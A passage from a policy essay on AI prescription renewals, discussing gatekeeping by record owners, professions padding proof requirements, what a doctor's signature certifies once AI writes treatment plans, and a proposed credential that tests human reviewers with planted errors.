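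The owners of the records would be the new gatekeepers. If a renewal needs three proofs at 50 cents each, they add $1.50 to Doctronic's $4 price. A database owner that sells its own AI agent could also answer competitors' requests slowly or refuse them. The state could prevent much of this by requiring owners to publish prices based on cost, treat all customers equally and answer within a fixed time.

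Professions could less visibly shape the list of required proofs to serve their own interests. A rule that every renewal needs proof of a doctor's visit in the past 30 days would look like a technical safeguard, but it would bring back the paid visit that the AI was supposed to replace. Each requirement should therefore lapse after a few years unless there is evidence that it prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

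### What a credential certifies once AI does the work

Each of these designs still relies on a human credential. The Cicero bill requires a medical director, the AMA wants a qualified physician, and the apixaban check confirms that a prescriber has a licence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) raises the problem of what such a credential certifies once AI does the work.

Patients used to be able to infer from a licensed doctor's signature that the doctor had passed difficult exams, had probably thought about the case, and would answer for a mistake. They relied on the licence because good judgement was scarce and they couldn't check it themselves. If an AI system writes the treatment plan and a doctor signs it, the signature no longer shows that the doctor exercised any judgement, even if the plan is excellent.

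The main remaining promise is that someone will answer for the result and can tell when the AI is wrong. Insurance could replace much of that accountability, as the Cicero bill assumes. Recognizing the AI's errors is a separate skill that ordinary exams don't measure. The AMA's policy calls for a doctor who could provide the same service without AI, but the dermatology study suggests that this isn't enough, because doctors gave up many of their own correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

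A credential for reviewers could require each candidate to check a set of AI-written plans, some with dangerous errors. Examiners would count how many errors the candidate caught and how many good plans the candidate made worse. The regulator could then plant a few known errors in reviewers' ordinary work, and stop them before they reached a patient, to see whether people who had passed the test were still checking for errors. Anyone who passed could do the job, including a nurse practitioner or a pharmacist. Doctors would have reason to oppose opening the job to others, and AI companies might dislike the scheme too, because reviewers who had to catch planted errors couldn't approve prescriptions as quickly.
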